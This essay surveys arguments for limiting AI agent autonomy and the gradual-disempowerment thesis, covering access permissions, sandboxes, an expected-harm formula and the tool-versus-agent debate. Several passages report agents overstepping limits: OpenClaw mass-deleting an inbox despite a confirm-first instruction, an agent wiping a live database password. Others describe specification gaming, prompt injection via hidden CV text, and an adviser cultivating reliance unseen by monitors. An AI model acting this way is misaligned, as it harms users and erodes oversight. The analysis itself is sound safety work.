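# Gradual disempowerment and the case for limiting AI autonomy in connected systems

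## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a goal from a person, chooses its own steps and carries them out with software tools. For example, a chatbot can suggest a time for a meeting, while an agent can check everyone's diary, pick the slot, send the invitations and cancel conflicting appointments. Most agents today run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Companies began to market agents widely at the end of 2024, and by 2026 agents were in use in critical infrastructure and defence.

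People who want to restrict these systems usually fear one of two things. The first is an accident, in which an agent on a live network deletes or breaks something people depend on. The second is gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues described in a 2025 paper. In this scenario, humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover. Both fears lead to the same dispute over how much access an agent should have.

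### Three claims

The access claim is that an AI system's permissions can make it dangerous even if its abilities are modest. Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that identical models carry different risks if one sits in an isolated test environment while another uses tools or feeds into consequential decisions. They add that even fairly limited systems can become hard to control once people deploy them at scale. Six government security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom came to much the same view from practice. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), they wrote that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. That is slightly too strong, because privileges determine how bad an accident can get, but the number of accidents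 also depends on how careful the agent is.

The isolation claim is that barriers outside the AI system limit damage whatever causes the failure. Isolation here means any technical barrier that limits what a system can reach, whatever it tries to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its engineering account *How we contain Claude across products*. If passwords never enter the closed environment where an agent runs, no one can steal them from there, whether a user, the model or an attacker. Training, by contrast, shapes only what a model tends to do. Sienicki and Sienicki point out, however, that a restriction works only as far as people can enforce it, and only if no human or connected system offers another route to the same action.

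The cost objection is that isolation gives up so much usefulness that people will not keep it up. This is a prediction about behaviour, and someone can accept both of the other claims and still make it. OpenClaw is a free assistant program that runs on the user's own computer. Krebs on Security (2026) described it as most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life, and quoted the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly, who thinks the economics make widespread adoption "inevitable regardless of the security tradeoffs". The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which rules out much of what buyers want them for. The programmer Willison (2025) posted a developer's account of giving coding agents more and more permissions to see how far their productivity would go. One agent got access to the developer's live cloud systems, wiped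 a database password and locked the network.

Some evidence points the other way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists the risks of agents as a deterrent to adoption and describes safety and security as a key bottleneck. If that is right, leaving an agent unrestrained also has a commercial cost, and competition creates some pressure to limit access as well as to expand it.

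### Read, write and execute access

Suppose an office uses an AI assistant to manage its calendars. Read access lets the assistant see when a colleague is free. Write access, which is permission to change or delete data, files or settings, lets it move or delete the colleague's meeting. Execute access, which is permission to run commands or programs, lets it run a script that shifts every appointment in the company by an hour. Running that script on a test copy of the calendar would harm nobody, but running it on the production system, the live system that customers or the public depend on, would make several thousand people turn up at the wrong time.

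Execute access tends to be the widest of these permissions because a program can do anything its account allows, including things no designer offered as an option. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) accordingly puts systems that write and run their own code at the top of its scale of autonomy. Autonomy is still separate from ability. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats it as something developers can choose without changing a system's capabilities.

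A permission's extent matters as much as its kind. The six agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can see all meeting data when it needs only the data of the person asking. Kind and extent together determine the blast radius, the most damage that one failure of a system could do, given its access. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says this radius depends on the agent's passwords, file permissions, network routes and tools, and that a warning in the prompt removes none of them. An office can tell its assistant never to delete a meeting, but the assistant still has permission to do so.

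### Failure without advanced ability

The simplest cause of failure is error. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that OpenClaw had begun mass-deleting messages in Yue's inbox despite an instruction to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security recounted that Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. Deleting email is a simple task, and the harm came from allowing the agent to do it in bulk with nothing outside the agent to interrupt it.

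An agent can also cause damage by doing what someone asked, if the person asked badly. The six agencies imagine an agent told to maximise the time a system stays up. Because security updates require restarts, the agent achieves its goal by switching them off. Engineers call this specification gaming, and it can happen without malice or malfunction. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) says the reduced human oversight that makes agents useful also leaves more room for them to misread what the user meant.

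The remaining cause is hijacking by an outsider, most often through prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone plants text where an agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them.

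In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where an applicant hides text telling the model to approve the application. Older software had a comparable weakness, in which databases ran commands that attackers had typed into web forms, and programmers fixed it by keeping commands and data strictly apart. David C doubts that anyone will manage the same for language models, because the models do not distinguish between the two. The advice is therefore to assume some attacks will succeed and to judge a system by the worst an attacker could do with direct use of its tools. Even a mediocre agent can be useful to a hijacker, who already has a plan and needs only the agent's access.

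One remedy David C mentions is to lower a model's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant opening a stranger's email would then have no rights over the calendar, because the stranger has none. The rule is neat, but it is also a small example of the cost objection, since the proposal's author conceded, according to the news site The Record, that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

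Ability still matters. Anthropic's engineers observe that stronger models misread situations and make obvious errors less often than weaker ones, but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, sometimes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Better models therefore change the mix of failures, and it is hard to predict how much they reduce the total.

### Forms of isolation, from weakest to strictest

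Human approval of each action usually comes first on the list, although it is a check on behaviour, not a barrier. The assistant proposes to move a meeting, and a person clicks yes or no. If the person approves the wrong thing, nothing else prevents it. Approval fatigue, the habit of agreeing without reading, weakens the check, and long tasks make it impractical. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's models, found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The six agencies would keep approval for actions where an error would be serious, such as deleting critical records, and would have the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions those are.

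Read-only access is the mildest true barrier. The assistant can look at the calendar and propose a change, but a person or a separate account with narrower powers makes the change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends read-only access as the default but warns that an agent can disclose in its output anything it can read. Restricting read access as well can leave the agent with incomplete information. The same work cites a report on a year of agent deployments inside a company, where overly narrow permissions had this effect and broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences.

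Egress control limits which outside addresses a system may contact. It addresses the data leaks that read-only access still allows. Willison's well-known formula, repeated by Krebs on Security, is that a system is open to data theft if it can see private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Egress control restricts the third of these. It doesn't stop an agent with write access from deleting files inside the network, so the usual ranking of egress control above read-only access is a little arbitrary, and a cautious office would want both.

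A sandbox is a closed software environment that limits what a program can reach. It normally restricts files, programs and network connections, so the calendar assistant might be able to change only one folder and a copy of the calendar. Anything inside the sandbox is still exposed to the program. The strictest limit is an air gap, which means having no network connection to the outside. An air-gapped assistant could rearrange the appointments on its own machine, but someone would have to carry the results to everyone else by hand.

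### Expected harm

Anthropic's engineers split the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Adding the volume of work gives a simple formula:

expected harm = number of actions × chance of a harmful failure per action × damage per failure

The figures below are invented. They assume that each employee of a company triggers 20 calendar actions a day on 250 working days a year, and that one action in a million causes a harmful failure. They also assume that a failure costs $20,000 in lost time if the assistant can change every calendar in the company, but $200 if it can change only the calendar of the person asking.

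| Invented case | Actions per year | Chance of harmful failure | Damage per failure | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employee, access to all calendars | 5,000 | 1 in 1 million | $20,000 | $100 |
| 5,000 employees, access to all calendars | 25 million | 1 in 1 million | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| The same, with an agent ten times as reliable | 25 million | 1 in 10 million | $20,000 | $50,000 |
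| 5,000 employees, original agent, access only to the asker's calendar | 25 million | 1 in 1 million | $200 | $5,000 |

A single user would wait two centuries, on average, for a failure. The whole company gets 25 a year from exactly the same agent. Making the agent ten times as reliable helps a great deal, and narrowing its access helps ten times more in this example, because isolation acts on the damage per failure and leaves the other two factors alone. (In practice the separation is less clean. Human approval lowers the chance of failure, and so does a rule that keeps an agent away from web pages where someone may have planted instructions.)

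There are few real figures for the chance of a harmful failure. The closest in Anthropic's usage study is that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool uses, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Most of these were presumably what the customer wanted, since sending an email counts as irreversible. The study also found signs of a human in the loop for 73% of the sample. These proportions are rough because Claude did the classifying and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

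The formula gives an average, which understates the risk from systems that fail rarely but badly. If many organisations rely on the same model, their failures may also happen at the same time, making the worst year much worse without changing the average. An attacker chooses actions deliberately, so for hijacking, the sensible damage figure is the whole blast radius.

### Accidents and the slow loss of influence

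Unlike an accident, which has a date and a cause, gradual disempowerment can happen without anything going wrong: people could lose their say even if the chance of a harmful error were zero. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how each decision to hand a task to a more efficient system may be reasonable, while the decisions together weaken the institutions through which people challenge outcomes and change the arrangements. They distinguish this from sudden catastrophe, and they do not count delegation as disempowerment as long as people can realistically take the authority back. Both risks increase when someone lets a system act without a person in between, often because a competitor already has. Dependence also makes accidents harder to respond to, since an office that has forgotten how to run its own calendar will find it harder to withdraw the assistant's permissions after one. The *Singapore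 Consensus* accordingly discusses sudden and gradual loss of control under one heading. Isolating a system, however, protects better against accidents than against gradual disempowerment. A sandbox can stop an agent from deleting a database, but as Sienicki and Sienicki note, even a system that only produces text has influence when people rely on its recommendations.

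## The 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the fullest account so far of how people could lose influence to systems simply by relying on them. Its scenario does not require AI systems to conspire, whereas most earlier work on AI catastrophe imagined a system that outwits its operators and seizes control. A conference version, *Position* (2025), appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning with the blunter subtitle "Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment".

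Other researchers had described similar risks earlier. In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a world that gets steadily better at improving whatever it can measure, such as reported crime, but loses sight of what people wanted the measures for. Andrew Critch's "production web" was a network of automated companies that trade mostly with one another until they use up resources people need to live. Atoosa Kasirzadeh described accumulative risk, which Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises as a build-up of lesser harms, including manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, that weakens institutions until they collapse. Kulveit and colleagues added an explanation of why institutions have served people tolerably well so far, and why they might stop.

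### The six claims

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
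4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others more likely.
6. If enough of them drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, possibly to the point where they cannot keep themselves alive.

Alignment usually means that an AI system pursues what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole institutions. Their most original idea is implicit alignment, in which institutions serve people's interests because they depend on people's labor and cooperation. A finance minister who cares nothing for the public still loses revenue when workers fall ill, and a general who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will do it. Nobody designed these checks, and people seldom notice them because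 no state has ever managed without human workers and soldiers. That also makes the idea hard to test, since states have varied in how much they depended on their people but have always depended on them to some degree.

### The economy

People influence an economy as buyers and as workers. Buyers determine what is worth making, and most of them earn their money from firms that need their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could learn the new tasks too. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites economic models in which full automation pushes wages down to the cost of the computing that could do the same work. It also cites a rival view that new tasks for people might keep appearing.

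Competition pushes firms to delegate decisions to AI. A manager who keeps people in charge of purchasing may pay more and decide more slowly than a rival who hands it to AI, and as AI improves, each human check looks more like a delay. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist this pressure to lose their positions to people who give way. Firms can therefore contribute to human disempowerment without any of them wanting it. The argument that agents outcompete tools rests on the same competitive pressure.

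That outcome could be mild or severe. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of wealth and decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need. Sienicki and Sienicki describe something like the milder case, in which people might stay numerous and prosperous yet permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction.

A relative loss can become an absolute one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an economy grows a hundredfold while total human income only doubles. The human share of income falls from 100% to 2%, yet at constant prices people can buy twice as many manufactured goods as before. The supply of land, however, can barely grow. If rents rise in step with the economy, people can afford only a fiftieth of the land they once could, and they will have trouble housing and feeding themselves however cheap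 manufactured goods are.

### Culture

Culture here includes beliefs, news, art, habits and relationships. For most of history, ideas that ruined the people who held them spread poorly, because ideas needed people to carry them and groups needed their people to be productive. A sect that forbids its members to work or eat, for example, soon dies out. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and perhaps pass ideas among themselves, an idea can spread widely while harming the people who follow it. Existing bad incentives make this worse. A company that sells attention already gains by keeping people on their phones, and an AI companion that adapts to each user could do that much more effectively.

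*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, accepts the point about the missing brake but doubts that culture will run out of control. It argues that people will still decide which culture sells if they still have most of the money, and that people whom AI exploits will do visibly badly, so others will copy those who are thriving. The second argument is convincing for visible harms such as debt or neglect, but less so for a habit that nearly everyone has picked up, because few people are left to compare with.

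### The state

Citizens influence a state explicitly through elections and implicitly because it needs them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. What political scientists call a rentier state gets its income from sources such as oil instead of taxing its people's work, so it has less reason to bargain with its citizens or invest in them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would similarly have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented.

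The comparison may understate the danger, since even an oil state needs people to staff its ministries and army, and AI could remove that dependence as well. But Norway was already a settled democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. That suggests institutions can outlast the incentives that helped build them, at least for some decades. Political scientists also disagree about how much oil contributes to autocracy.

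*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) describes how the change might proceed inside a government. Public argument driven by outrage makes deliberation look wasteful, so institutions treat human judgment as a bottleneck and delegate more decisions to AI. Officials then get less practice and lose the ability to challenge what the systems decide. Voters keep their formal rights throughout. This mechanism is a proposal rather than a finding, but simpler technologies have already led people to lose skills they stopped using.

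### How the three reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that pressures in one of these systems spill over into the others, which makes it hard to use one system to repair another. For example, voters may support a bill that would reserve some jobs for people, but the companies that would lose money from it can spend their growing profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. If AI also writes much of the news and answers voters' questions, those companies may have some control over how the bill is described. If the treasury depends on taxing the same companies, ministers have their own reasons to let the bill fail. Each defeat leaves people with less income, and so with less influence over the next bill.

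The spillover could also help people. A public that still votes could tax AI profits early and use the money to keep its economic influence. The paper's pessimistic conclusion therefore depends a good deal on whether people act while they still have influence in at least one of the three areas.

### Limits on autonomy as stopgaps

Kulveit and colleagues discuss rules that would require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI autonomy in certain fields or prevent AI systems from owning assets. They favour such limits but expect rather little of them. A limit gives up some of the value that AI could have produced, and the more it gives up, the more someone stands to gain by evading it. Limits will therefore hold only if adoption is very wide, among rival states as well as rival companies, so they regard limits mostly as stopgaps.

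This is the cost objection, raised by people who want the limits to succeed. Suppose two freight brokers compete, and a rule requires a person to approve every booking, at a cost of 3% of revenue. Each broker could save that 3% by breaking the rule, and in a business with thin margins the savings may equal most of the profit. If a broker in another country has no such rule, the brokers who comply may lose their customers even if nobody cheats.

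The argument is much weaker for limits that sacrifice little. Restricting a calendar assistant to the calendar of the person asking gives up almost nothing, so there is little to gain by evading the limit. Expensive limits can also last if regulators can enforce them. Airlines put two pilots in the cockpit of a large passenger jet, although one would be cheaper, because aviation authorities around the world require it. An inspector can count pilots, but it is much harder to check whether the person approving freight bookings reads them. A rule requiring human oversight could therefore formally remain in effect for years after the oversight had stopped.

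### An AI that only gives advice

Limiting an AI system's access would not limit the influence of its advice, even if everyone kept to the limit. For example, a housing office might use a system with no write or execute access to read applications and recommend who should get a home, while a clerk makes the decision. If the recommendations were good, the clerk would almost never disagree. After some years, the office might stop training clerks to judge cases because their judgment so rarely changed the outcome. The system would then in effect allocate the homes, even though its permissions had not changed.

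Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a mathematical model of this process. Let ε be the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each exchange it changes as follows:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With invented values of 0.1 for η and 0.02 for δ, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 10% of the time after one exchange, about 60% after ten and 77% after twenty, before levelling off at 83%. Oberman's example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions, finds them usually right and stops checking. A year later the driver's goals are the same, but the driver cannot reconstruct the route alone.

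Oberman considers an adviser that earns a reward whenever the person approves of an answer. Encouraging reliance benefits this adviser later, so it is worthwhile only if the relationship lasts long enough. In a worked example, the adviser's best strategy is just to answer when sessions last fifteen rounds, but to cultivate reliance when they last sixteen. A monitor that looks for distorted advice could miss this, because a message can deepen reliance while recommending what the person was already going to do.

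In Oberman's model, the popular safeguard of certifying at launch that a system has little influence guarantees almost nothing, because the influence grows with use. An outside cap on that influence does limit how much control the person can lose, and resetting the system's memory often enough removes its incentive to encourage reliance. Neither measure restores control lost to earlier advice. The model leaves out people who listen to advice and then form a different plan of their own, so it describes passive users better than attentive ones.

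Some people do use AI passively. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, found cases of Claude writing complete personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. The study looked for situational disempowerment, in which a person ends up with distorted beliefs, or judgments and actions that do not reflect their own values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential for this. Deferring to an assistant does not by itself count as disempowerment, and rightly so, since people defer to doctors and plumbers without losing control of their lives.

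*Who's in Charge?* also suggests how small effects of this kind could lead to the scenario in Kulveit and colleagues' paper. Before people compete with autonomous agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from those values even though a person signs off on everything.

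### What isolation could still do

Isolation might slow the process by keeping people necessary. Mohseni's model shows why being necessary matters. In the model, people and an AI system that is indifferent to them divide one unit of resources. Without human help, the system produces a fraction θ of its full output. With human help it is fully productive, but people take a share x of the resources, so it produces 1 − x. It therefore gains from the partnership only if x is less than 1 − θ.

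If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of them to live as well as they did before AI. If a tenth is also enough to keep human labour and institutions going, a bargain can satisfy both sides only while θ is below 0.9. Above that, the system does better alone than it would by giving people the tenth they need. An AI system that does not need people will leave them that tenth only if they can threaten it with a loss of more than a tenth of its output. The condition on θ depends on how much the system still needs people, not on its raw ability.

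An approval requirement creates this kind of need artificially. The system cannot act until a person agrees, so the person has something to withhold. But the company that runs the system can remove the requirement by changing a setting, and competition gives it a reason to. A person who can no longer judge the proposals also has little to bargain with, even if the rules require their approval.

Keeping decisions reversible looks like the more promising use, since it lets people take their authority back. A housing office that withholds write access from the system keeps the authority to decide, and it can disconnect the system without untangling it from the live records. It would also need clerks who can still do the work. To help them stay in practice, it could have them decide every tenth application before they see the system's recommendation. That would take some time, and it would also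 show how often the clerks and the system disagree.

### Would everyone lose, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* grants that wages may disappear but denies that all humans would then lose power. People would still own the AI systems and the machines they run on. If the systems earn no wages, the income goes to these owners, who can have AI invest it. If the systems do earn something, governments can tax it. On this view, power passes from most people to a small number of shareholders, executives and officials. The paper estimates that the disempowerment of all humans after researchers have solved technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

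That figure is a guess from notes its author calls "very rough", but the complaint behind it is fair. Kulveit and colleagues explain more clearly how workers would lose their income than how owners would lose their assets. Whether owners keep their assets may matter little to someone with no shares, but it affects the remedy, because ordinary taxes and competition law can apply to a human owner.

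The notes also express doubt that the few people in charge would gradually lose control without noticing. Leaders of a handful of states and AI companies could ask truthful assistants what was about to happen to them. Because they would deal with one another repeatedly, they might well agree on a halt. The same reasoning extends to everyone else if each person has an AI delegate, a system that faithfully represents that person's interests. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing delegates, but they deny that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would be enough.

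There are good reasons for that doubt. A citizen's delegate may have far less computing power than a ministry's, and so lose most arguments. People may also ignore sound advice, as governments have often done with climate science. Some problems need nearly everyone to cooperate. For example, an arms race continues if only half the countries in it accept their delegates' advice to stop. Better advisers might make agreement easier or mainly make everyone better at bluffing, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

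Mohseni adds that delegates may not stay loyal. If AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster than others, alignment lasts only while someone reliably penalises those variants. Monitors, developers who retire a bad system and customers who leave it can all do this. These penalties work only while people, or systems loyal to people, can still impose a loss.

### Would a peaceful loss of power be bad?

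In the discussion beneath Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett questioned whether the outcome would be so terrible. The English aristocracy lost much of its relative power in the industrial revolution, yet individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, and most other people came to live better. Barnett thinks people and AI systems with different goals could likewise trade to their mutual benefit. People would own land, businesses and investments and live on the income, as retired people do now. Barnett adds that AI systems may deserve moral consideration, in which case it is hard to see why human influence should always come first.

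Ian Turner replied by asking what people would have to sell once machines did nearly everything better. If AI systems also managed capital better, they would earn higher returns and might eventually own all of it. Barnett answered that the law could protect people. Any individual today is hopelessly weak compared with the rest of society, yet most do not live in fear of it because its laws protect them. Turner asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat.

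Barnett's comparison with the individual is good, but it assumes much of what is in dispute. The law protects a weak person today partly because the police, judges and voters who uphold it are people who need the same protection. This is a form of implicit alignment, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to fade. Mohseni's model supports Turner on another point, since an agreement can be peaceful and acceptable to both sides and still leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met. Although Barnett has argued elsewhere, as Mohseni notes, that an AI system that doesn't need humans has less reason to harm them, such a system would also have less reason to look after them.

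These replies don't refute the moral part of Barnett's case, but it depends on AI systems having experiences or interests that matter morally. If they have none, nobody gains what people lose. The moral argument also applies much better to relative disempowerment than to absolute disempowerment, because Barnett assumes that people remain comfortable.

### Would people fight back?

Jedlička thinks the scenario is unlikely to unfold as Kulveit and colleagues describe, because their account leaves out resistance. Both their account and Kasirzadeh's include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but little that might slow things down. In Jedlička's view, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and change direction, and it would be historically unusual for a society to slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The most consequential disruption may come before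 the technology does, from conflict over what people expect it to do. Jedlička calls this kind of disruption a social singularity.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but their reply, that pressures in each system spread to the others, shows only that resistance would be difficult. Jedlička argues persuasively that the paper leaves out politics. Political conflict wouldn't necessarily improve the outcome, though, since Jedlička expects AI's path to branch, reverse or jump, and a fierce conflict could push governments to automate their armies sooner. In October 2026, CBS News brought gradual disempowerment to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, which quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem".

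A slow danger might also leave time to deal with it later. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recommends postponing most of the work because people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that control may decrease so subtly that people notice only after they have ceded authority. Waiting is sensible if there will be a reliable early warning, so the disagreement depends partly on whether anyone can measure the loss of control.

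### Measuring the loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking several indicators. In the economy, these are labour's share of income and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. In culture, they are how much popular content AI produces and how attached people become to AI companions. In politics, they are AI's role in drafting policy and whether laws are growing too complex for people to understand. Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to look for tipping points beyond which people could not recover their influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that even for military systems alone the concept still needs a formal definition, without which it is hard to know what a longitudinal study should count.

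Labour's share of income is the easiest of these measures to look up, but it is hard to interpret. In the United States it began to fall around 2000, long before language models, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growth of dominant firms, among other things. A further fall would fit the theory without showing that AI was responsible. It also wouldn't show that income had stopped going to people, because money that stops going to wages goes largely to profits, which belong to human shareholders. The labour share could fall almost to zero while people still owned everything.

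Figures on delegation are more relevant to the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues. Anthropic's usage study estimates how often a human is in the loop, and repeating it each year would show whether people are withdrawing. However, it would count a person who approves without reading as involved. Delegation could also be measured in AI companies' own research, because their staff have early access to the best models. But an estimate of how much research an AI system leads depends on what counts as leading and who does the rating, and a few AI laboratories are a poor guide to the rest of the economy.

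*Who's in Charge?* comes closest to showing a trend, reporting that the potential for disempowerment rose over time in conversations that users had submitted as feedback. It is unclear whether the models changed, people became more trusting, or different users began sending feedback. Users also rated conversations with this potential more highly than others. If users in general share that preference, consumer choice, one of the explicit controls in Kulveit and colleagues' account, would reward assistants that weaken people's judgment.

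## Proposals for AI that cannot act on its own

Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on autonomy mostly as stopgaps, but other writers have expected much more of them. These writers hoped that if an AI system only supplied information and people did everything else, nobody would have to solve the harder problem of giving a powerful system the right goals. Both this idea and the prediction that people would not stick to it predate today's agents.

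### Oracles and tools

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University published *Thinking inside the box*, a study of "oracle AI", which does nothing in the world except answer questions. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous, partly because it could persuade its keepers to let it out.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a less restrictive approach the same year in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with superintelligent AI. He modeled it on Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the proposal.

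In Karnofsky's account, an agent and a "tool AI" both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some result, given the available data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool describes it to a person, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, and would probably be able to do so in very advanced AI. He also argued that a tool would not need to be confined, because it would have no aims of its own and so no reason to mislead anyone.

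Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, classed the proposed AI in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* as a kind of oracle that makes plans without modifying itself. Another forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, points out that a plan can use the AI itself as a resource. If a haulage firm asks a tool for the cheapest way to run its lorries with the resources it has, the best plan may well be to put the AI in charge of the lorries. The tool needn't deceive anybody to give this advice, and the firm may be right to take it.

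Oracles and tools both depend on people to check their output. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern repeats Bostrom's observation that some answers are easy to check. For example, an AI might take a day to find a school timetable without clashes, and a secretary could confirm in an hour that it has none. But people can only test a new tax policy by trying it. Gwern also credits Armstrong with the warning that a summary can leave out the one drawback people would have cared about.

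### Why agents might win

Gwern, an independent essayist, first published the argument in 2016, years before companies began selling agents. It begins with the claim that users want results, but a tool leaves the last step to them. A driver uses Google Maps to get somewhere and would often prefer not to drive at all. Investors want to make money more than they want excellent advice about shares.

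Supplying the rest takes time. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how far one slow step holds back a whole process. If a person's part takes a given share of the total time, then improving everything else can achieve at most this:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ the person's share of the time

In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in an automated trading system, so better software can never make the system more than twice as fast. More importantly, keeping the person slows the system by a larger proportion as the AI improves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank's software takes nine minutes to examine a payment and an employee takes one minute to approve it. Removing the employee would save 10% of the time. If the employee's speed stays the same, removing them would save half the time once the software needs only one minute,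 and more than 98% once it needs one second.

People may also make the results worse. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which human players could consult chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters won by choosing among several programs' suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people contributed little beyond preparing openings. Chess is a favourable case for this argument because every game has a clear result and losing does little harm. Gwern's comparison with aviation is weaker. Human error causes most airline accidents today, but counting accidents leaves out those that pilots prevented.

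Gwern's more original claim is that acting makes a system more intelligent as well as more useful. A system that can choose what to look at next needs far less data. For example, a laboratory might want to find the temperature at which a vaccine spoils, to within a thousandth of the range it is testing. If it stores samples at random temperatures, it needs roughly a thousand. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs about ten, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. In the general result that Gwern cites, choosing examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε).

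Some skills are almost impossible to learn without trying them. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, so a system that studied it would have nothing to imitate. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned from records of human games until it played like a professional, and it became superhuman only by playing against itself. Expert records also leave out terrible moves, because experts avoid them, so Go programs trained only on expert games could respond badly to strategies so poor that no expert had ever tried them. Gwern concludes that a tool that is safe in the sense of not being an agent may still be unsafe because it is stupid outside routine use.

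Gwern also argues that an agent should be able to match any tool, because it can always choose to answer the question and do nothing else. He grants that the agent must first gather enough experience to know when to hold back. On a production system, it could delete other people's files while gaining that experience.

Gwern concludes that a world of tool AIs would be unstable because somebody will always prefer an agent, and competitors in a market or an arms race will have to follow. Law and the fear of rare disasters may delay this, "but the pressure will always be there". Gwern's military example is the Pentagon, which had promised to keep people in the decision loop for armed drones but by 2019 was discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

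### What the argument leaves standing

The essay's forecast about products has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains AI companies' later move to agents the same way the essay does: agents make business sense and users want them. This strongly supports the economist's version of the cost objection. Eric Drexler made a serious contrary forecast in 2019, which Gwern lists among further reading. He argued that narrow tools would win economically despite the advantages of agency.

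The claim about learning has much weaker implications for access. Many of the "actions" Gwern lists take place inside a computer, such as choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to work on a hard problem and which training example to study next. AlphaGo played against itself on simulated boards. A developer could let a system learn by acting in a sandbox and then give it read-only access to customers' records. The developer would lose whatever the system might have learned from acting on those records, which may be a real loss, but would keep most of the benefits Gwern describes.

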